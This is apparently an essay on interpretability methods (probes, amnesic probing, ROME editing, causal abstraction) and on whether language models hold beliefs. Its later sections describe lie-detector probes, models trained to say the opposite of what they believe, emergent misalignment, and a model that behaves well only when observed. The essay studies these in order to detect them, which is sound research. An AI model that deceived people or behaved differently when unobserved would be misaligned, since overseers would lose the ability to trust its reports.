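A probe can find a property that the network never uses, so researchers who want to know what produces a behaviour have to change something inside the network and observe the output. This is also the most direct test of Davies's idea that one internal cause produces many answers. Suppose a model completes dozens of differently worded prompts about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". Several internal structures could produce those answers, but their outputs would differ if a researcher removed one part of the processing or rewrote it to favour "Rome".

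| What produces "Paris" | If she removes one part | If she rewrites one part |
|---|---|---|
| One cause for all prompts about the tower | Every answer about the tower fails | Every answer about the tower becomes "Rome" |
| A separate entry for each prompt | One answer fails | One answer becomes "Rome" |
| Two causes, either of which is enough | No answer fails | The stronger cause wins |
| One mechanism for all landmarks | Answers about other landmarks fail too | Other landmarks move to Rome too |

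Budding uses the contrast between the first two rows to explain how interventions could answer Quine. But the results in the first row would not distinguish explicit storage from tacit knowledge, because a stored statement that the network retrieved every time would also be one cause for all the prompts.

### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses the grammatical properties that probes find in it. They started with an ordinary linear probe. If the probe reads a property along the direction w, they replace each list of activations h with

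h′ = h − (w · h / |w|²) w

Now w · h′ is 0 for every input, so that probe can no longer distinguish the inputs. Other directions may still carry information about the property, so they train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they check how often BERT still predicts the right word. For comparison, they also remove the same number of random directions.

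At BERT's last layer, before any removal, it predicted about 94% of words correctly. (This is easy, because in this version of the test BERT could see the word it had to predict.)

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Words right after erasing the property (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
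| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing, but erasing this information did not harm the network's performance. Across the six properties in the study, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasing the property. Six properties are too few to establish much about properties in general, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a network can carry decodable information that it isn't using at that point.

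The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks. BERT has only 768 dimensions at each position, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing the same number at random did nearly as much damage. The evidence for parts of speech is much stronger. When the researchers hid a word and had BERT predict it from context, erasing part of speech reduced accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one sentence, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate". The difference between conjunctions and nouns makes sense if BERT was using part of speech, because knowing that the hidden word is a conjunction nearly determines which word it is, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands of possibilities.

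BERT may still use phrase boundaries despite these results. Erasing them from the middle layers did some harm when the word was hidden, so BERT may use them there and no longer need them at the end. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of the information, losing about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The layer with one unit for a plural subject and another for a plural verb is an extreme case. No linear probe can find agreement errors there, so the procedure would stop before removing anything, and the next MLP could still detect every error.

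### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Removing something from a network's internal states can show that an answer depends on it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network stores a particular fact in a particular place by trying to replace the fact there. Budding's case for tacit knowledge is based on this experiment. It used GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021), which are tiny by 2026 standards.

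They first looked for the place by a method they called causal tracing, which takes three runs:

1. The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researchers record all its activations. "Paris" is the likely answer.
2. They add random noise to the embeddings of the tower's name, so that the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about. "Paris" becomes unlikely.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but at one layer and position they put back the activations from the first run and let the remaining layers carry on.

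A restored state's importance is measured by how much it raises the probability of "Paris" above its level in the noisy run. Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability GPT-2 XL gave the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the tower as the model processes "Tower", and that attention later carries the relevant fact to the end of the sentence.

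They then rewrote the weights of one such MLP, using a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. In its last step, an MLP multiplies a list of inner activations k by a table of weights W. Let k\* be the list it computes at the end of the name "Eiffel Tower", averaged over several contexts. The researchers searched for an output v\* that would make the model answer "Rome" while hardly changing how it continued "Eiffel Tower is a". They then changed the weights so that, for any k, the MLP gives

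W′k = Wk + (v\* − Wk\*) (u · k) / (u · k\*)

where u is k\* adjusted for the patterns of inner activation that are common in ordinary text. If k is k\*, the fraction is 1 and the output is v\*. If u · k is 0, the output stays as it was. So the edit affects other inputs only to the extent that they resemble the tower's name in this respect.

Meng and colleagues tested this on thousands of false facts. After an edit, GPT-2 XL ranked the new answer above the old one for essentially every prompt used in the edits and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it ranked the right answer higher 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before. Ordinary further training on the new fact also carried over to 88% of paraphrases, but the figure for similar subjects fell to 40%. On the project's web page, Meng and colleagues describe an edited model that treated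 the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome even when a prompt asked about travelling there from Berlin. When they instead changed the weights of a late attention module, the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome", but when asked what the tower was, it called it a symbol of France.

This is close to what the first row of the table predicts. But every paraphrase kept the subject's exact name, from which the researchers had computed k\*. The experiment therefore shows that a single change can control the answers to many prompts that contain "Eiffel Tower", but not that one cause controls the answers however a prompt refers to the tower.

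### What the edit does not reach

*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests of edited models using prompts that left out the name of the edited subject. Given a prompt about the famous sights of Rome, the edited model talked about the Colosseum, as it would have before the edit. Given one about Paris, it still put the Eiffel Tower there. An edit that changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English worked when the prompt named her, but not when it described her by a film she had been in. After another edit changed what the model said "cheese" came from, it still said that "fromage" came from milk. Some edits to one kind of cheese did affect other kinds.

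*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested the editing method ROME on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7b. ROME scored much lower when the test reversed the fact or used a synonym than on the prompt it had edited. The study concluded that the edits change brittle patterns in token choice more than they change factual knowledge.

Some implications did carry over. After an edit that moved New York's Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond, so it must have combined the new location with what it had already learned about Scotland. The name "Liberty Island" in the prompt triggered the edited response, which the later layers could then use. A prompt that begins with Rome and asks for its famous tower never produces k\*, so it doesn't trigger the edited response.

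The failure with reversed facts has two possible explanations. The original model may have had separate causes for "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The famous tower in Paris is the Eiffel Tower", perhaps because it learned them from different sentences. In that case the edit changed one and correctly left the other alone. Meng and colleagues take this view, and say that changing both directions requires two edits. Or both statements may have had a single cause, and ROME overrode its effect on one of them later in the computation. The edited model's answers are the same either way, so they can't show how the original model stored the fact.

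The LessWrong post cites a case from another project that suggests overriding does occur. After the model was edited to place the Louvre in Rome, it completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". An edit that only pushed the model towards "Rome" whenever "Louvre" appeared would have this effect, and it would also pass most tests that use paraphrases about location.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

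In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best in the layers where tracing locates a fact, as they should if tracing finds where the model stores it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing located many of these facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit, but edits to the usual layers worked anyway. At layer 6, the standard choice, edits worked very slightly worse for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

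Part of the reason is that ROME achieved at least 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing did no better at predicting how well edits carried over to paraphrases. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

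Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them do. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could hold any fact. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer *can* hold "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", but not that it used to hold "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Tracing is still evidence of where the information about Paris was while the model processed the sentence. The tracing result that the last token of the subject's name matters most also holds up on average, since edits there carried over better than edits at other tokens. But a successful edit no longer supports the claim that the original fact was in the weights that the researchers changed.

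Later editing methods nevertheless kept the assumption about early and middle MLPs. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) lists three such methods, MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit, and repeats the tracing on a two-layer toy model before applying the methods. This is sensible if the aim is to make edits work, since the choice of layer matters for that.

The same problem arises with properties other than facts. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined a method for making a model more truthful. Its inventors had used probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention modules, and had then added a vector to the output of each. With these simple edits, the chosen heads did far better than 16 random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. The chosen heads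 now did about as well as retraining across the whole model, but the random heads often did just as well, so the result is not good evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five worked as well as the full retraining, although probes had found little about truthfulness in any of the five. The first comparison had favoured the chosen heads because the method for making the edits relied on the same activations as the probes.

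### Waking a pathway that the network does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an edit can succeed in the wrong place. Their smallest example is a network that receives a number x and returns it. It has three hidden units with the values

h = (x, 0, x)

and its output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which is x. The third unit does all the work. The first also carries x, but nothing reads it. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

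Suppose the input is 3, and a researcher wants the network to behave as if it were 7. She could copy the third unit's value from a run on 7, or she could leave that unit alone and copy only the part of the activations along the direction (1, 1, 0). The difference between the two runs along that direction is (2, 2, 0), so the activations change from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), and the output becomes 2·2 + 3 = 7. A probe along this direction would also read x perfectly, because the first unit carries x, but that unit has no effect on the output. The intervention changes the output only through the second unit, which normally carries no information.

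Many researchers count a pattern as a representation if they can decode the expected content from it and if changing it changes the behaviour as expected. Lampinen and colleagues use roughly this criterion. The direction (1, 1, 0) meets both conditions, although the network never uses it to carry x from input to output.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and then breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier research traced how the model does this and found no important role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched that MLP for a direction that would make the model favour "John", and found one that reduced the logit margin between the names by 46.7%. They then removed the part of the direction that later layers can't read. This should have made little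 difference if the direction was genuine, but the reduction fell to 13.5%. Replacing the MLP's entire activations slightly increased the margin.

By contrast, intervening on a direction in the running total after the same layer reduced the margin by 140.7%, so the model now usually preferred "John". The reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the relevant later heads can't read. So interventions on directions can succeed for the right reason, and these tests can help tell when they do.

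Makelov and colleagues concede that "real" and "dormant" are only labels in the toy network, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer makes the false direction look like the true one and vice versa. In GPT-2, however, the same rotation would have to mix the numbers in an MLP with those that bypass it, and these are separate parts of the model.

They also showed that a ROME edit in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction of this kind. When they removed the part that has no effect on the output, the intervention hardly raised the new answer's probability. Most of these MLPs should therefore allow a successful edit whether or not they hold the fact, which would explain what Hase and colleagues found.

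### Causes that hide other causes

An intervention can also hide causes. Suppose the logit margin for "Paris" over "Rome" is a + b, where a = 2 comes from the MLPs that process the word "Tower" and b = 3 comes from another route. A researcher makes a strong edit that sets a to −10. The margin drops to −7, the model answers "Rome", and she concludes that she has found the cause of "Paris". If she had set a to 0, the margin would have been 3 and the model would still have answered "Paris". A strong edit to the other route could also have changed the answer to "Rome", and it would have hidden the MLPs' contribution.

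ROME is prone to this mistake because its search for v\* raises the probability of "Rome" as high as it can without disturbing the model's description of the tower. Hase and colleagues suspect that an edit to one layer can override information the model has accumulated over five or ten others. Gradually increasing the strength of an edit would help show how much it had to override.

Weak interventions have a different problem, which is that they can miss a real cause. Suppose the second route is a backup that contributes 3 only when the first contributes nothing. In normal use, a is 2 and b is 0. If the researcher removes the first route, the backup takes over and the model still answers "Paris". She may conclude that the first route did nothing, although it had produced every normal answer. Philosophers use the term preemption for cases where one cause produces an effect and keeps a second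 cause from acting, but the second would have produced the effect if the first had been absent. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that language models contain backup components that stay inactive until a researcher disables others.

A researcher can detect a backup route by recording its activity on a normal run, when it should be inactive, and by removing it together with the main route, but only if she already suspects that it exists. She can't test every combination of layers, because a model with 48 layers has 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) sets that she could disable. So if the answer stays the same after one part is removed, that is weak evidence that the part was idle.

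### Matching a network to any algorithm

Researchers can also test a complete account of how a network works. In causal abstraction, they write down an algorithm and propose a map between its variables and the network's activations. They then run the network on two inputs, use the map to transfer one variable's value from the first run to the second, and check whether the output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. If the outputs match for nearly every pair of inputs, they say the network implements the algorithm.

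The map itself may compute the variable that a researcher claims to find in the network. Suppose one layer records whether the subject is plural (a) and whether the verb is plural (b), and later layers compare them. A researcher claims that the first of these layers has already made the comparison and holds the result E, which is 1 for an agreement error. She maps each pair (a, b) to the pair (E, a), which loses no information because b can be worked out from E and a. To transfer an error into "The cats sleep", she keeps a = 1, sets E to 1, and maps back to a = 1 and b = 0. These are the activations for "The cats sleeps", so the later layers detect an error. Her account passes every such test, even though the layer holds only a and b, and her map computes E from them.

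In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, which was also the basis of Pimentel and colleagues' argument about probes. Sutter and colleagues also found maps that scored 100% on the task with Mary and John for language models with random weights, although those models can't do the task.

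The usual reply is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the false claim about E, because no weighted sum of a and b gives the exclusive-or. It can also distinguish between accounts that are otherwise equivalent, such as the two ways of labelling the discs in Othello-GPT. But a linear map will miss a variable that the network uses in some nonlinear form, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Researchers can partly address this by trying the same class of maps on an untrained network, as they do with probes.

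Researchers can also test a map on new inputs, which detects maps that have only memorised the old ones. It doesn't detect a map that computes the variable itself, like the one for E, because that map works for any sentence. Makelov and colleagues tested the false direction in GPT-2 Small on new names, objects and sentence patterns, and this didn't reveal that it was false.

A better test of the claim about E is to intervene without using the map. If the layer had already compared subject and verb, and later layers used only the result, then fixing a at 0 for every sentence should make no difference. In this network, it causes "The cats sleep" to be treated as an error. A defender of the map could reply that fixing a also changes E, since the map computes E from a. But then E is not a separate state that later layers could use instead of a and b, which contradicts the original claim.

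## When a decoded signal counts as knowledge or belief

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Her probe outperforms its controls, and changing the activations along that direction changes the model's answers. She can say that the direction tracks truth and affects the output. Saying that the model believes the statements on the true side is a further step.

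Philosophers disagree about when a decoded signal counts as knowledge or belief. On a representational account, such as Fodor's, a system believes something if it contains a state that has the right content and plays the right role in the system. A probe could then find the belief itself. On a dispositional account, to believe something is to be ready to act and react in certain ways, so a probe could find only something that helps cause those actions and reactions.

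Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a representational answer for language models. They first argue that being trained only to predict the next token doesn't rule out having beliefs, because what training rewards is different from how the system achieves it. Evolution rewards reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might likewise track truth because this helps it predict text, though Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model does.

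Researchers look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on it. To find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow, you can let her choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A model can't receive the dollar, and the offer may not motivate it, but researchers can read and edit its activations.

### Accurate probes that failed on negations

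Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements, which a state can meet to different degrees. The first is accuracy. What the probe reads should mostly be true, at least for statements the model ought to get right, because one reason for attributing beliefs to a model is to explain its success. Similarly, an interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language assumes that they are right about whether it is raining, though perhaps not about monetary policy.

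A probe's accuracy is easy to measure but can be misleading. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were very good at telling true sentences from false ones. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences in a paper they later condensed for LessWrong as *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. The probes may have learned something like whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together, which doesn't change when the sentence is negated.

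Adding negations to the training data is easy, but other properties are much harder to separate from truth. Researchers need settled facts to test a probe, and settled facts also tend to be easy to check online and accepted by most people in the West. A probe that detected either of these properties instead of truth would pass the same tests. The difference would show up on disputed questions, such as whether climate change will cause a global recession by 2050, but nobody has the answers needed to check the probe.

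### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid the need for right answers. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they gave the model one text that ended with "Yes" (x⁺) and another that ended with "No" (x⁻). They then trained a linear probe p on the activations to minimise the average of

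[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. This term is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. To stop the probe from just detecting the last word, the researchers first subtracted the "Yes" texts' average activations from those of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. The method doesn't determine which of its two groups is the true one, so they reported the more accurate of the two labellings.

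Across five models, the probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for favouring one answer. A probe trained with the right answers reached 83.7%. When prompts for one model, UnifiedQA, began with questions answered wrongly, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to have found knowledge that the model's answers did not reflect.

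Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the training objective doesn't single out probes that track truth. For any yes-or-no feature of the question, such as whether it mentions a cat, let h be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 otherwise. For a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the first term of the objective is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is 0. The second term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0, so a probe that only detects whether the question mentions a cat gets a perfect score.

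The proof leaves open whether a linear probe could find such a feature in practice. The probe has to reverse its answer between the "Yes" and "No" texts, so it needs an exclusive-or of the feature and the last word, which a linear probe can't always read. Farquhar and his colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. They asked whether film reviews were positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

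In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict what Alice thought of the film. In another, the prompt described Alice's attitude only in general terms, and nearly half of the probes still learned her opinion on the questions that attitude applied to. Simpler methods that ignored consistency gave similar results, so the consistency objective may have contributed little to the original success. The probes seem to have found whatever stood out most in the activations, which in some datasets was the right answer.

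Herrmann and Levinstein's second requirement is coherence. They want the decoded beliefs to be roughly consistent, to stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and to extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". This is a reasonable requirement for a belief, but the opinions that a model attributes to Alice could meet it too, because a character's opinions can be as consistent as anybody's. Any method that relies on consistency has the same problem.

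### One decoder and a job to do

The third requirement, uniformity, is that the same decoding method should work across different subjects. A probe trained on cities should also work on plants and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for the researcher's benefit, since a uniform representation would let her read the model's view on questions whose answers she doesn't know. They cite evidence from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark that the direction separating true from false can differ even between plain and negated statements about cities.

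This makes uniformity the least convincing of the four as a condition on belief. A model might record truths about cities in one way and truths about numbers in another, and use both well. Herrmann and Levinstein would say that such a model has beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them. They also expect the standard to change as decoding methods improve, which makes more sense if the standard is for whether researchers can read a model's beliefs than for whether the model has them.

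The last requirement, use, is the most important. The model must rely on the state as one relies on a belief. In one of their examples, a person is leaving the house in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then alters the model's activations to move "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false side. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the state to work out its advice. This is a better test than asking the model whether the sentence is true, because an edit might change only that answer.

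Use is hard to test thoroughly because how a system uses a belief also depends on its aims. If a researcher changes a plural subject to a singular one, the model should switch from "are" to "is". But an honest model and a deceptive one will say opposite things, even though both benefit from accurate beliefs. A researcher who doesn't know the model's aim can't predict how changing a belief should change its answers.

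*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested a range of models against all four requirements. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing their activations along the probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. These results are more encouraging than the early ones, though Makelov and colleagues showed that a successful push can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

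### Models that play a part

A language model asked to speak as Darwin will say that the luminiferous aether transmits light. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) investigated whether such a model also comes to represent the claim as true. They wrote false statements, some that a historical figure would have accepted and some that he would have rejected. A linear probe trained on ordinary true and false statements scored them on a scale where 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

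The researchers changed models in several ways and also tested their behaviour. In one test, they made the model state a claim and then told it that many experts disagreed. In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the probe's score for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. The model defended the claims 14.2% of the time and reasoned from them 34.5% of the time. A more thorough kind of character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62.3% of the time and reasoned from them 70.1% of the time.

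The probe's score shifted most in models with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful examples makes a model misbehave broadly. In these models, the score for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. But they defended false claims 56% of the time, somewhat less often than the character-trained models did. The comparison is rough because the claims were different, but it suggests that the probe's score is a poor guide to how firmly a model will defend a statement.

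Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, instead of belief. One of their results fits this worry. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after the simpler training, which had raised the score by only 0.05, so they scored about 0.38 beforehand if both figures are on the same scale. In a model that isn't playing anyone, a probe for truth should score the aether close to 0, while a probe for plausibility would score it somewhere in the middle because serious people once wrote about it at length.

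Probes designed to catch lies have similar trouble with characters. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, using 8,916 responses from models playing people with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed, particularly at telling a character's correct answers from its incorrect ones. This suggests that some probes were partly detecting the character.

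To test a lie detector properly, researchers need a model that is known to believe the opposite of what it says. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained thirteen such models and checked their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning and on further tasks. When models lied because a prompt told them to, detectors worked better on more capable models. But on the thirteen trained models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the models' reasoning was still 82% accurate, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. Cooney concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

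To establish what the models really believed, Cooney looked at how they reasoned and what they did on other tasks, rather than relying on a probe. According to a dispositional account, belief consists in reasoning and acting in such ways.

### Belief without an inner record

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel developed an account of this kind from Ryle's. His example in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) is Joe, who believes that there is beer in his fridge. Joe is disposed to say so when asked, to go to the fridge when he wants a beer, to feel surprised if he finds none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. On this account, having the belief means matching enough of this pattern, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient. If Joe is stingy, he may tell a thirsty guest that he has no beer. This doesn't count against his believing that he has some,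 because he would still go to the fridge himself once the guest had left.

The pattern of dispositions can also be incomplete. Suppose Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but thinks that Budweiser isn't a type of beer. Schwitzgebel doesn't think there must be a yes-or-no answer to whether Joe believes there is beer in the fridge. We can say which dispositions Joe has and which he lacks, and there is nothing more to discover.

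On this account, no activation could contain a belief, because a belief is a pattern across many situations, including some that never arise, and an activation occurs in only one. Even the weights would only cause the pattern. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel compares beliefs with personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert consists in being outgoing, and someone with a very different brain could be just as extraverted.

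He supports this by asking why we care about beliefs. Your friend Trina might think plaid dungarees are hideous, and your friend Jordan might be disposed to say, do and feel all the same things about them despite having a completely different internal architecture. If the word "belief" applied only to Trina, we would need a new word for what the two have in common. We would use the new word far more often, because what they share is what matters when we choose a birthday present for either of them. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he adds that representationalists struggle to say which stored representation governs a particular behaviour. Ramsey, Stich and Garon raised much the same difficulty, using Inspector Clouseau as their example.

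Schwitzgebel's pattern includes conscious experiences such as surprise, so a system that has none would be at best a borderline believer. For machines he therefore proposes a second concept, belief\*, which leaves experience out. A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it

- consistently says so when asked directly,
- often says so when it bears on something else,
- rarely denies it or claims not to know,
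- draws the obvious conclusions from it, and
- keeps to it unless it receives contrary evidence.

When he tried the models of early 2025, he thought they met these conditions for items of common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not in general. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave iron as the element two places to the right of manganese, then gave cobalt a few lines later. Those models are long out of date, but the same questions can be asked of their successors, one belief at a time.

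One experiment on belief shows how uneven the pattern can be. It is odd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve models mostly recognised this, and that most accepted the sentence much more readily when a speaker was only reading it from a worksheet. But what the models would say in a given situation didn't match the situations they inferred when somebody else said the same thing. Their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a rule about such sentences. Where a judgement comes from doesn't matter to a dispositionalist, but this mismatch should, because somebody who fully understood what assertion requires would get both tasks right.

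Dispositions also help distinguish a model's beliefs from claims it makes in character. A model speaking as Darwin asserts that there is an aether, but if it gives up the claim as soon as anyone objects, it lacks most of the dispositions that belief involves. Friedman and Duede (2026) go further in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, arguing that attempts to read beliefs from internal states are too fragile, so interpretability must be grounded in behaviour.

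Behaviour may have to settle what counts as knowledge or belief, but researchers observe only a small part of what a model would do. A model that behaved well only when observed could pass any number of behavioural tests. Its dispositions would still include what it would do unobserved, and its internal states might be the best evidence of that. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines both representations and dispositions to act, which seems sensible whichever of the two constitutes belief.

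### Answers that a model never gives

The two accounts come apart most clearly over the claim that models know more than they say. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave this claim a precise form. They measured how well a model knows the answer to a question by how reliably it ranks right answers above wrong ones. If S(q, a) is a score for answer a to question q, then

K = the share of pairs (a, ã) for which S(q, a) > S(q, ã)

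where a is a right answer and ã a wrong one. The score can be external, which means that it uses only the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs, or internal, such as the output of a linear probe on its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external one.

The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B nearly always answered "BMW". When asked whether each suggested answer was correct, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same probability. The probe ranked both right answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones.

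On average, K was 40% higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best external score, which would be a rise from 0.5 to 0.7, for example. The difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't given it once in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues describe these as cases in which the model perfectly knows the answer but can't produce it, and compare them to having a word on the tip of your tongue.

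The probe probably isn't just measuring what the model is likely to say, because it preferred answers that the model practically never gave. It also can't succeed just by recognising easy questions, because it compares answers to the same question. But we usually expect much more of someone who knows an answer than ranking it first among a set of candidates. A person who picks "Volvo Buses" from a list may only find the others less likely. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check related facts, such as whether a model that knows Paris is the capital of France also knows that Paris is in France. By Schwitzgebel's standard, a model that never gives the answer lacks the most central disposition, so crediting it with the belief would require showing that it uses the fact in other ways.

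### A model that answers YES to everything

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied an extreme case of the gap between internal states and answers. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change. The model answered YES to all 1,200, so it was right exactly half the time.

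A linear probe on the model's activations scored 0.96, which is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one (chance is 0.5). The researchers tested the probe only on forms of argument that weren't in its training data. Judged by this figure alone, the model seems to have a lot of knowledge that its answers don't show.

Even without a probe, the logit margin for YES over NO ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with a score of 0.89. If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever the margin is above 0. Nearly all the margins were far above 0, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above it. Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 4 and an invalid one a margin of 2. The model answers YES to both, though anyone who saw the margins could tell them apart.

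Villuri and colleagues corrected the bias towards YES by raising the threshold from 0 to about 2.9. They fitted this one number on 29 forms of argument, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for each form. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The examples hardly improved the ranking, but they moved the average margin to almost exactly 0. The bias didn't come from training the model to please its users, since an earlier version without that training also had it.

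Comparing the probe with the margin gives three possible diagnoses for a model whose answers are no better than chance:

| Diagnosis | Probe | Logit margin | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | a new threshold |
| Concealment | high | near chance | reading the internal states |
| Absence | low | low | none |

The small model's trouble was mostly miscalibration, with a little concealment, since the probe still did somewhat better than the margin. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe barely beat the margin, 0.99 to 0.98. The researchers found absence in a task where an ant follows directions on a grid and the model must check the ant's final position. On long paths, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58. "Absence" means that no linear probe found the answer, though the activations may still have contained it.

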